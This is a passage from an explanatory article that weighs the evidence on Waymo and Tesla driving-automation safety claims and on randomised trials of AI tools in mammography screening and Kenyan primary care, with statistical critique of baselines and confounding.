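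San Francisco's smaller reduction is probably due to the baseline. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars stayed mostly within San Francisco itself, where streets are denser and crashes more frequent. Waymo uses a baseline for the city, weighted towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. With that baseline, it finds a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, larger than anywhere else.

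Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the institute's figure of 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported injuries explains a factor of about 1.5. The remaining gap, which is more than threefold, must come from geography and from differences in how the two sources count crashes and miles. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is lower than both baselines. Applying the same correction to the institute's figure raises it to 1.87, and Waymo's rate is 64% below that.

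The mix of cities hardly affects the overall result. The human rate of 4.06 is weighted by how much people drive in each city, but Waymo does a larger share of its driving in San Francisco, where the human rate is low. Weighting the human rate by Waymo's mix of cities lowers it to 3.84, which changes the reduction from 68% to 67%.

The result depends much more on the researchers' judgment about which crashes people would report. Before they removed the crashes they thought would go unreported, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes, or 7.4 per million miles, which is 83% above the human rate. If they had kept only the crashes they were sure people would report, Waymo would have had 25, and its rate would have been 88% below the human rate. Waymo's rate would match the human rate if the researchers had been wrong about 139 of the 308 crashes they rejected.

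They checked their judgments against signs of police involvement in the federal data. Police were involved in 68% of the crashes marked "yes", 42% of those marked "maybe" and 16% of those marked "no". If the same 16% of Waymo's rejected crashes belonged in the count, its total would rise from 64 to about 113, and its rate would still be 44% below the human rate.

### Why the reductions range from 68% to 95%

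The table below compares the main results. The intervals for Waymo's running totals and the insurance claims are calculated from the published figures, treating the human baseline as exact.

| Outcome | Source | Waymo's count | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable crashes | Teoh and colleagues | 64 | 203 | 68% (60–75%) |
| Injury crashes | Teoh and colleagues | 14 | 74 | 81% (68–89%) |
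| Injury crashes | Waymo | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag crashes | Waymo | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | Waymo | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Property-damage claims | Swiss Re | 9 | 75 | 88% (77–95%) |
| Injury claims | Swiss Re | 2 | 25 | 92% (71–99%) |

The two estimates for injury crashes agree closely, although the studies correct for differences in reporting in opposite ways. Waymo counts minor injuries in its taxis' crashes and adds unreported injuries to the human figure, giving 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for the taxis and 3.77 for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues leave out Waymo's minor cases and add nothing to the human figure, giving 0.28 and 1.49. In both studies, the taxis' rate is just under a fifth of the human rate. Teoh and colleagues' estimate is less certain, partly because seven of Waymo's crashes had an unknown severity.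 If all seven injured somebody, the reduction would be 72% instead of 81%.

The reduction is smaller for police-reportable crashes because they include many in which someone hits a stationary Waymo. In 28 of the 64 crashes in the institute's study, the Waymo had stopped before the impact. Driverless cars in general are unusually likely to be stationary when a crash happens. Jang's study of crash types found that in sideswipes between two vehicles travelling in the same direction, the driverless car was stationary 65% of the time, compared with 6% for human-driven cars. Serious injuries are more likely when vehicles collide at speed, as they do at intersections, and Waymo's cars have avoided nearly all of those crashes.

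Jang cites a Waymo study of the company's first 7.1 million miles, which found a larger reduction in injury crashes (80%) than in police-reported crashes (55%) compared with human drivers.

Waymo's cars can have 88% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers but only 68% fewer police-reportable crashes because most crashes that other drivers cause don't lead to claims against Waymo. People file liability claims against the driver they hold responsible.

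### Other possible explanations

Waymo and its partners produced most of this evidence, and Quartz reported in July 2026 that critics had called for more independent studies. Axios describes the institute's study as independent, and none of its three authors works for Waymo. But they relied on Waymo's mileage figures and its own descriptions of crashes, and two of them had helped Waymo employees write the RAVE checklist. Companies don't always report honestly. Teoh and colleagues cite a federal consent order against Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, for failing to report a pedestrian crash fully.

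Waymo would have had to be very dishonest to fake its result, though. If its cars crashed as often as human drivers, it would have had to overstate its mileage more than threefold to show a 68% reduction. In California, companies must also report the mileage of their commercial driverless services to a state regulator, as Chen and Shladover describe. Alternatively, Waymo would have had to hide about 139 crashes that were serious enough for the police, most involving another driver who could have complained. Waymo also publishes its crash list and mileage for other researchers to check.

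Another objection is that Waymo chooses where it drives. Its cars use city streets that the company has mapped in advance. The studies based on police reports exclude freeways for both Waymo and human drivers, but the insurance study's human baseline includes them, because insurers' claims and mileage estimates cover all of their customers' driving. Waymo's adjustment for neighbourhood partly corrects for where its cars drive, but nearly half of its crashes in the institute's study happened on streets with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Nobody has mileage by speed limit for both groups, so it isn't clear how much of the reduction in injuries comes from driving on slower streets. Waymo doesn't seem to avoid driving at night, since 41% of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. None of the cities in Waymo's comparison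 gets much snow, so the results don't show how its cars would perform in a snowy winter.

The human baseline also includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that it wants to know how its service changes the current situation on the roads, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Rough arithmetic suggests that removing drunk drivers wouldn't change the conclusion. If they drove 5% of the miles and had 30% of the crashes, everyone else's crash rate would be 74% of the average (0.70 ÷ 0.95), and Waymo's rate ratio would rise from 0.32 to 0.43. A group of drivers would need 68% fewer crashes than average to match Waymo. Very careful drivers in modern cars might manage that, but the available data can't show whether they do.

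Waymo's cars sometimes request help from remote workers in confusing situations. The company says that this has always been part of the design and that an outside audit found its practices in line with the industry's best. The remote workers don't bias the comparison with human drivers, but the crash rate measures the safety of the whole service, including the software, maps and remote workers. If the fleet grew faster than the remote workforce, the safety record might not continue, as San Francisco's power cut showed on a small scale.

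Empty cars explain some of the reduction in injuries. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the institute's police-reportable crashes, 31 were empty. If these crashes had been as likely to injure someone as those with people in the Waymo, and every crash of unknown severity had caused an injury, Waymo would still have had about 66% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Without the adjustment for empty cars, the reduction is 75%. Waymo also points out that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell as much as injury crashes.

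The empty miles matter more when we compare trips. If a Waymo drives two miles in total for every mile with a passenger, a 68% reduction per mile becomes a 36% reduction per passenger trip compared with a private car making the same journey. For injury crashes, an 82% reduction becomes 64%. Waymo would compare better with ordinary taxis, which also drive around empty.

Teoh and colleagues warn that extra traffic from robotaxis could reduce or reverse the benefit to the public. Waymo answers that it would have to increase overall driving by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes, but it miscalculated, and the correct threshold is higher. At a rate ratio of 0.18, Waymo would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile it replaced before total injury crashes went up.

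### California's freeway ban

The strong results for surface streets don't apply to freeways, where Waymo has driven much less. Freeways are a large part of the driving that automated cars might take over. In the institute's data, 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the areas Waymo serves happened on freeways, and the comparison excludes all of them.

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The ban covers the company's two driverless permits, for testing and for public service, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Six days earlier, three Waymos had driven into an active construction closure on US 101, as Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reported. In another incident, a Waymo on Highway 280 in San Francisco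 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic.

Waymo had already suspended freeway driving and recalled its fleet after the 13 construction-zone incidents in the spring. *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* (Roads & Bridges) reports that in some of them the cars had passed ramp-closure signs. The department judged that the corrections had not worked, and found "recurring incursions" by Waymo's vehicles "into active construction zones" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

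Waymo replied that the incidents on US 101 involved no collisions or injuries. It also paused freeway driving in the rest of the country while it reviewed its performance. Until then it had offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was the company's second freeway pause of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

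A crash rate would not include the incursions on US 101, or a robotaxi illegally passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. The department acted because workers on foot were at risk and the same mistake kept happening. When a fleet has driven few miles, repeated near misses can reveal a fault long before crash statistics do. If human drivers had as many serious crashes per mile on freeways as they do on the surface streets in Waymo's comparison (0.21 per million miles), Waymo would need about 14 million freeway miles without a serious crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower.

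Human drivers also enter closed construction zones, sometimes with fatal results, and nobody has compared how often they and Waymo's cars do so per mile. The ban therefore doesn't show that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers on freeways. There is too little evidence to say which is safer there, which is a good reason not to assume that the 82% reduction in injury crashes applies to freeways.

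### Cruise, Zoox and other operators

Cruise is the best-documented operator apart from Waymo, and its record is less encouraging. It announced that over its first million driverless miles, its cars had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. The human baseline was an estimate from a study of leased ride-hail cars: one crash every 15,414 miles, or about 65 per million miles. Chen and Shladover thought this rate was probably too high, because the study may have counted some crashes twice and applied an inflated rate to the whole city.

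In their own comparison with Uber drivers, Chen and Shladover found that Waymo's driverless cars had a lower crash rate and Cruise's had a higher one, though the samples were small. Cruise's cars looked much safer than human drivers when a different baseline was used.

The institute's study offers only indirect evidence about Cruise because it lacks the company's mileage. It classed 35% of Cruise's reported crashes as serious enough to report to the police, compared with 18% of Waymo's. By its assessment, Cruise's car was or might have been the main cause of 22% of the company's police-reportable driverless crashes, compared with 16% for Waymo. Cruise stopped its driverless service in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

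Even less is known about Zoox. The institute attributed ten police-reportable crashes to its vehicles but classed none as driverless, so they provide no evidence about how Zoox's cars perform without a person on board. Jang's study of crash types, which did not need mileage data, provides weak evidence about operators other than Waymo. With Waymo excluded, driverless cars still rear-ended other vehicles about one-seventh as often as they were rear-ended. But the 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0 to 0.45, and the data end in 2024, before several newer services had driven much.

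None of this supports a general claim that driverless cars are safer than people. Driverless car companies can differ in their sensors, software, maps, remote staff and choice of streets, so Waymo's record doesn't show that Zoox's cars or Tesla's robotaxis are safe. Teoh and colleagues limit their conclusion to Waymo's current technology and locations. They recommend that federal regulators require every operator to report its mileage by month and place, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately, so that researchers can calculate the same rates for all of them.

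## Driver assistance that a person must supervise

Waymo's cars have no driver, but most cars that can steer themselves still need a person to watch the road and take over when the software fails. More than half of the new models on sale in 2023 were available with such a system, according to IIHS (2024). There is much less evidence that these supervised systems prevent crashes than for Waymo's cars, or for the automatic emergency brakes that usually come with supervised systems.

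### Emergency braking and continuous steering

Automatic emergency braking acts only when the car is about to hit something, so drivers don't come to rely on it from minute to minute, and most leave it switched on. A supervised driving system combines adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, with lane centring, which steers continuously. Drivers have to switch it on, and most do so only occasionally. While it is on, they watch it instead of driving.

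Continuous control could prevent some crashes that emergency systems miss. Drivers using adaptive cruise control leave longer gaps and change lanes less often. Lane centring should keep a car from drifting, whereas lane departure prevention, an emergency feature, steers it back after it drifts. But Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, points out that the emergency features already prevent many of the same crashes, and that supervised systems use similar sensors with the same weaknesses.

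The possible benefit is also small. Drivers use these systems mostly on freeways, and only 6% of American police-reported crashes in 2021 were rear-end or lane-departure crashes on interstate highways. A system that was on for half the miles and prevented every such crash while on would prevent about 3% of all crashes.

### Crash records of Nissans and BMWs

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which works with IIHS, compared insurance claims for cars with different equipment in 2021. Nissan Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property than Rogues without them. Adding adaptive cruise control or ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's supervised system, did not reduce these claims further.

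Among BMWs and Minis, warning and braking reduced these claims by 13%. Cars that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer claims, but adding BMW's supervised system, Driving Assistant Plus, did not reduce claims further. Cicchino later found that the BMWs with adaptive cruise control had a better emergency braking system, which used a camera as well as radar. On some models it worked at all speeds, while the simpler version worked only up to 35 mph. The better braking system may therefore explain the larger reduction.

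Insurance claims include many parking-lot scrapes, which could hide a benefit on freeways. Cicchino's 2024 study for IIHS therefore used police-reported crashes of the same Nissans and BMWs in 17 states between 2013 and 2022. It counted only crashes that the systems might prevent, estimated mileage from odometer readings, and adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the state and the model year. Nissan Rogues with emergency braking rear-ended other vehicles on freeways about half as often as those without it (rate ratio 0.51, 95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.71).

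The next table compares cars that had a supervised system with cars that had only the emergency features.

| Cars and crash type | Rate ratio on freeways (95% interval) | Rate ratio on roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan Rogue, rear-end | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Nissan Rogue, lane departure | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| BMW and Mini, lane departure | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

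The Rogues with ProPILOT had an advantage of about 25% in freeway rear-end crashes, and an even larger advantage on slow roads, where drivers rarely use the system and its lane centring works only behind another vehicle. Something else about these cars or their owners must explain at least part of the difference. If the slow-road ratio captures everything except the system's own effect, dividing the freeway ratio of 0.74 by the slow-road ratio of 0.57 gives a ratio of 1.30 for the system's effect on freeway rear-end crashes. The interval, roughly 0.8 to 2.0, is consistent with a modest benefit, no effect or considerable harm.

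Headlights are one possible explanation, because the advantage in lane departures was greatest in the dark and Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have good headlights. Better headlights wouldn't easily explain the difference in rear-end crashes, since drivers can see the taillights ahead. People who pay for optional equipment may also drive differently.

The study can't show that supervised systems have no effect, because Cicchino didn't know whether they were on when the cars crashed. Drivers in a trial of Volvo's system used it for only 8% to 20% of their freeway miles on average. If a system halved crashes while on, but drivers used it for 20% of their miles, total crashes would fall by just 10%. The study included only 69 freeway lane-departure crashes of Rogues with ProPILOT, far too few to detect such a small change. These were also early systems, and newer ones may work better.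 Still, the study found a large benefit from emergency braking in the same cars and no clear benefit from the supervised systems.

### Tesla's claims from 2018 to 2025

Tesla has made much stronger claims for its supervised systems. In 2018 it began publishing quarterly crash rates for Autopilot, which drivers used almost exclusively on freeways until late 2022. *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) collects these figures. Over the first 11 quarters, Teslas averaged about 28 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot on and 49 when people drove them manually with emergency braking and similar features active, a ratio of 0.57.

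Freeways are safer per mile than other roads. According to figures that Tesla released later, its manually driven cars in North America had 21 major collisions per 100 million highway miles in 2025, and 51 per 100 million miles on all roads. A system that had no effect on safety, but that people used only on highways, would therefore have had a collision rate about 0.42 times the rate for manual driving on all roads, which is better than the early Autopilot figures.

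In January 2023, Tesla revised its past reports and merged its two categories of manual driving, with and without active safety features. The merged rate should lie between the two original rates, but Goodall found that it was higher than both in 8 of the 11 quarters. Before the revision, Autopilot's crash rate for the first quarter of 2021 was about half the rate for manual driving with safety features. After the revision, it was about a fifth of the merged manual rate. Tesla said it had removed duplicates and crashes that didn't meet its threshold. Goodall considered several explanations, including missing crashes and miles, but couldn't tell which was right.

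Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also drives on city streets, making turns and responding to traffic lights. In July 2025 the company's chief financial officer said that a car using it was "10x safer". Reuters (2026) found that much of this advantage came from comparing different kinds of crash. Tesla counted its own cars' crashes only if an airbag or other restraint deployed. For the American average, it used a federal sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow, and counted every vehicle involved. When Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, redid the comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes on both sides, the advantage fell from ten times to about three.

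Even the threefold figure included Autopilot's highway miles and reflected a large reduction in risk from newer equipment. The average Tesla was 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 years for the average American vehicle. In November 2025 Tesla removed Autopilot from the figures and separated highways from other roads. But it still compared crashes that deployed airbags with crashes that required a tow, and it claimed that FSD had seven times fewer major collisions than the average driver.

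Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, compared the November figures with a better baseline, Teslas driven manually with active safety features. On highways, Tesla reported 8.9 million miles per major collision with FSD on, 5 million for the manually driven Teslas, and 1.5 million for the American average. FSD did 5.9 times as well as the average, but only 1.8 times as well as the manually driven Teslas. Those cars already did 3.3 times as well as the average, so most of the advertised advantage did not come from FSD. Benedetti found a distortion of about the same size as that 3.3-fold difference.

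Tesla defends its national baseline as the closest match in the government data, because most crashes in the wider police sample involve only property damage. This defence is weak, since the sample Tesla used also records whether airbags deployed. Another problem is that the federal data don't separate highways from other roads in the way Tesla does, so for its highway baseline the company took the split from its own manually driven cars and applied it to the national rate.

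Tesla's better argument is that the limitations of the national average don't matter much, because FSD also beats manual driving in Tesla's own cars.

### FSD against manual driving in Teslas

Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of evidence for European regulators, gives the most detailed version of this comparison. Its collision data for FSD come from customers in North America between January and October 2025. The table compares major collisions, which are severe enough to deploy airbags or similar restraints, between Teslas using FSD and manually driven Teslas with active safety features.

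| Road type | FSD miles (millions) | FSD collisions | FSD collisions per million miles | Manual collisions per million miles | Rate ratio (95% interval) | Rate ratio against manual Teslas in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 1,206 | 142 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.55 (0.46–0.66) | 1.00 |
| Main through road | 201 | 29 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.31 (0.22–0.45) | 0.57 |
| Urban collector | 423 | 162 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.50 (0.43–0.59) | 0.84 |
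| Local street | 82 | 49 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 (0.45–0.79) | 0.96 |

Across all roads, the FSD collision rate is 61% below the manual rate. But FSD did 63% of its miles on highways, compared with 46% for manual driving. Standardising for the four road types reduces the difference to 49%, a rate ratio of 0.51. With 382 FSD collisions, the interval is about 0.46 to 0.56, so chance can't explain the gap.

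Confounding might explain some or all of FSD's apparent safety advantage. Tesla acknowledges that its analysis doesn't control for traffic, weather, time of day or how difficult the driving was, and says that readers should not treat the results as "causal estimates from a randomized experiment". Suppose that 30% of manual miles on one type of road are difficult and have four times the crash rate of the rest. If drivers switch FSD off in difficult conditions, so that only 5% of its miles are difficult, FSD will look 39% safer than manual driving even if it has no effect.

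The cars and drivers may differ too. The FSD figures cover only cars with Hardware 4, a recent computer system, while Tesla defines the manual group by the cars' safety features, which older cars can also have. Owners who pay for FSD may be more careful drivers or live in places with better roads. Comparing the same owners with FSD on and off, on the same roads and in similar weather, would remove many of these differences.

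Tesla also decides which crashes to attribute to FSD. It counts a crash if FSD was on at impact or within the five seconds before, compared with 30 seconds under NHTSA's rule. Tesla says that five seconds allows for the time drivers need to notice a hazard and take control. Koopman argues that drivers can take much longer to respond to an unexpected danger, so Tesla's window probably leaves out some crashes that FSD contributed to. The window would have to leave out about 370 major collisions, nearly as many as Tesla counted, to erase the difference on its own. That seems unlikely, but a smaller omission combined with easier driving could erase it.

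Koopman also knows of several fatal crashes in which Tesla says the impact destroyed the equipment that should have reported them. This problem also affects Teslas driven manually, so it distorts the comparison with the national average more than the comparison within Tesla's fleet. Tesla doesn't publish a separate death rate for FSD.

Outsiders can't easily check companies' safety claims. In a 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senators Markey and Richard Blumenthal said that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts the details of its crash reports as confidential. They asked the agency to make companies disclose mileage, road types and the data behind their public safety claims. NHTSA has described its crash reporting as an early warning of defects and says it was not designed for comparing companies.

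### What the European tests add

The last column of the collision table compares North American FSD with people driving Teslas by hand in Europe, where major collisions are 38% to 45% less common on each type of road. After standardising for road type, FSD's advantage is only 12%. This comparison is unfair to FSD, which might also crash less on European roads, but it shows why we can't assume American results apply in Europe.

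Tesla has data from FSD in Europe, but the drivers were trained employees. It reports more than 793,000 miles in eight countries with no collisions "due to FSD performance". At the rates for manually driven Teslas in Europe, only about 0.2 major and 0.6 minor collisions would be expected over that distance. The absence of collisions is therefore weak evidence of safety, especially since Tesla's wording excludes collisions that it blames on something else.

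Tesla compares FSD with manual driving in the same European countries by counting how often automatic emergency braking activates, which is a surrogate outcome. Activations were 92% less common with FSD on highways and 70% less common on urban collectors. On local streets they were 4% more common, although that result is based on 37 activations in 54,000 miles. Tesla's trained drivers may also have chosen different routes and conditions than its customers did.

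Tesla has data on both emergency braking activations and collisions in North America, and the activations did not predict the collisions well. With FSD, activations fell most on local streets, by 84%, but major collisions fell least there, by 40%. FSD may brake earlier and more smoothly than people do, which would prevent many activations without preventing as many crashes.

### Drivers who stop watching

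Every collision rate for FSD measures the software and its driver together. Suppose the software alone would have 10 major collisions per million miles, and drivers prevent 98% of them by taking over. The rate is then 0.2 per million miles, about what Tesla reports. If drivers become less attentive and prevent only 96%, the rate doubles to 0.4, roughly the rate for manual driving on FSD's mix of roads.

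Better software can make this problem worse. If an update halves the software's failures to 5 per million miles, collisions will still increase unless drivers keep at least 96% of those failures from causing one, and people find it harder to stay alert when they rarely have to act. Studies that Cicchino reviews found that drivers did other tasks more often, and looked away from the road more often and for longer, when using supervised systems than when driving manually.

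Former Tesla employees who reviewed video from the cars told Reuters that some clips showed drivers taking over at the last second when FSD failed to recognise pedestrians in crosswalks. Reuters didn't see the clips, and nobody has said how often this happened per mile. But if the accounts are right, attentive drivers are preventing some serious crashes that FSD would otherwise cause.

Tesla says that its monitoring keeps drivers attentive. It reports 67% fewer signs of driver fatigue on highways with FSD than in manual driving. The system warned drivers about their attention in the seven seconds before 2.5% of FSD's 513 million lane changes, or about 13 million of them.

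These figures depend on the monitoring system detecting when people stop paying attention. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that a US congressman has asked NHTSA whether it does. If the system doesn't detect a sleeping driver, Tesla's statistics will include that driver as alert. The 43 cases suggest that the monitoring can fail, though they don't show how common sleeping is.

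Exaggerated safety claims can also encourage inattention. Reuters reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told shareholders in November 2025 that the company almost felt comfortable letting people "text and drive", while Tesla still said on its website that FSD required active supervision.

### The European decision

By early December 2026, the EU had not decided whether to approve FSD, which Tesla now sells in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving. The Netherlands approved it in April, and nearly a dozen other countries have followed, according to Faisal's *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (2026). The responsible EU committee discussed FSD at two meetings without voting. A vote is possible on 15 December, according to the *Q&A* (2026) from ETSC, a European road safety group.

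Approval needs the support of 55% of member states, or 15 of the 27, representing 65% of the EU's population. Germany's large population makes its position important, and Stan (2026), in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*, reports that its transport minister supports rapid approval.

Tesla has sent its disputed American statistics to Dutch and Swedish regulators. The Dutch authority says it tested the system itself on roads and test tracks and doesn't rely on marketing claims or outside statistics, according to 新浪科技's *特斯拉被指夸大FSD安全数据,欧盟审批遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report. Such tests can show that a car handles particular situations correctly, but not whether customers will crash less often with the system than without it.

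Tesla also wants exemptions from the UN rules for supervised systems, including one that would let FSD exceed the speed limit to match surrounding traffic. To support this, Tesla examined 708 samples in which the system drove above the detected limit, and found that in 98% of the high-speed cases it went no faster than the median speed of the surrounding traffic. Many of those other drivers may have been speeding too, so they are a less strict baseline than a driver who obeys the limit.

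### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. At first each car had a safety monitor in the front passenger seat, and other staff watched remotely, ready to take control. Nearly a year later, Reuters found that the company had only about 50 robotaxis there, some of which still carried monitors. Tesla had also begun service in Dallas and Houston.

In July 2025, when Tesla's robotaxis in Austin carried human monitors, one of them hit an SUV while turning right at 2 mph. Tesla first reported only property damage but later added that someone had gone to hospital, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also describes five crashes in December 2025 and January 2026. Tesla was still using monitors in some cars then, so these can't all be treated as driverless crashes.

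Fortune concludes from Tesla's own measures that people drive four times more safely than the company's robotaxis. That comparison may be as misleading as Tesla's claims for FSD, because company reports include trivial crashes, which made even Waymo look worse than human drivers until IIHS excluded them. The numbers are also small, and five crashes in two months is consistent with an underlying average of anywhere from 1.6 to 11.7 crashes over the same period.

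As with other operators, a fair comparison would need the robotaxis' mileage, reported separately for monitored and driverless rides. Former employees say Tesla spent months filming and labelling the streets of its Austin service area before the launch. Even a good record there would therefore be weak evidence of how safely FSD could drive customers' cars elsewhere without supervision.

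## AI tools used by clinicians

Researchers have randomly assigned patients and clinicians to use medical AI, but nobody has randomly assigned drivers to use Tesla's software. Confounding is therefore much less of a worry with medical AI than with cars. A large enough trial can settle whether a particular tool in a particular place changed the outcome the researchers measured. It is much weaker evidence about other places, later years and unmeasured outcomes.

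### Breast screening in Sweden

In Sweden's breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to AI-supported reading, as Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also helped the radiologists spot cancers.

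The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. They tend to be more aggressive than the cancers that screening finds, so their rate is a closer measure of harm than the number of cancers found at screening. The figures for cancers found at screening come from an earlier analysis of the same trial, which Sánchez (2026) describes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis.

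| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Sensitivity (share of all cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% | 1.09 |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% | 1.00 |

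Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group, or about 1.1 per woman instead of about 2. This is what we would expect if about one woman in ten got a second reader.

### "Not worse" and "12% better"

The trial doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers, although many reports led with a 12% reduction. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software, put that figure in the headline of its announcement, *MASAI RCT* (2026). The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group, and chance could easily produce a gap of 11. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, calls the reduction nonsignificant.

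The researchers designed MASAI as a non-inferiority trial with a margin of 20%. The upper end of the confidence interval was 1.18, just under the limit of 1.20. The trial therefore supports, though only narrowly, the claim that AI-supported reading is not much worse than two radiologists. By a rough calculation, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the upper end past 1.20. Distinguishing a true reduction of 12% from chance would take about 590,000 women in each group, eleven times as many as MASAI had.

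The absolute numbers are small. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women screened. That is 21 fewer per 100,000, with an interval from 70 fewer to 28 more.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant but is easy to overinterpret. Radiologists in the AI group found about 76 more cancers at screening, but the group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years if screening had missed them. Even if interval cancers had not fallen, sensitivity would still have risen to 78% because radiologists found more cancers at screening in the AI group.

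The benefit of finding those extra cancers depends on whether they would have caused harm later. Finding a cancer before it causes symptoms can save a woman's life, but it can also lead to surgery for a cancer that would never have harmed her. Doctors call the detection of such a cancer overdiagnosis. The European panel notes that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of benefit. But as Sánchez points out, MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

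ScreenPoint also announced 27% fewer aggressive interval cancers (43 against 59). Chance could explain that gap too, since its 95% interval runs from about 51% fewer to 8% more. The clearest gain in the trial is the radiologists' time saved, which a screening programme could spend on difficult cases.

### Where only one radiologist reads

In the United States, a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so MASAI's baseline of two readings differs from the care that AI would replace there. Most of the labour saving would disappear because there is no second reading to drop. But one radiologist probably misses more cancers than two, so there may be more room for AI to improve detection.

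In MASAI, two radiologists still read the mammograms of the women with the highest risk scores, who were the most likely to have cancer. The trial therefore does not show that one radiologist with AI matches two without it, or that one with AI beats one alone. An American clinic that bought the software and kept its single reader would be using a method that MASAI did not test.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez points out other limits. The trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and radiologists of moderate to high experience, and it recorded no data on race or ethnicity. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a later study of several ways to use AI in screening, also warns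 that improvements depend on the tool and on how a screening programme integrates it into its work.

### AI Consult in Kenya

General practice is harder to measure than mammogram reading, which is a narrow task where researchers can count the cancers afterwards. Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of medical training treat conditions ranging from fevers to high blood pressure. Its AI Consult software, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, checks the patient's record as the clinician fills it in, but the clinician still makes every decision. A green mark means the software has found no concerns, yellow means it has advice that the clinician can open or ignore, and red brings up a warning that the clinician must acknowledge.

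*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Penda had split the clinicians at random within each of 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians, chosen by OpenAI, read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. They rated each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%).

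The published figures imply that the raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. The raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, which shows that "error" was partly a matter of opinion. Agreement between pairs of physicians was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement wouldn't favour either group, so it doesn't explain the lower error rate with the tool.

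When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had AI said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and Penda got answers from fewer than 40% of patients.

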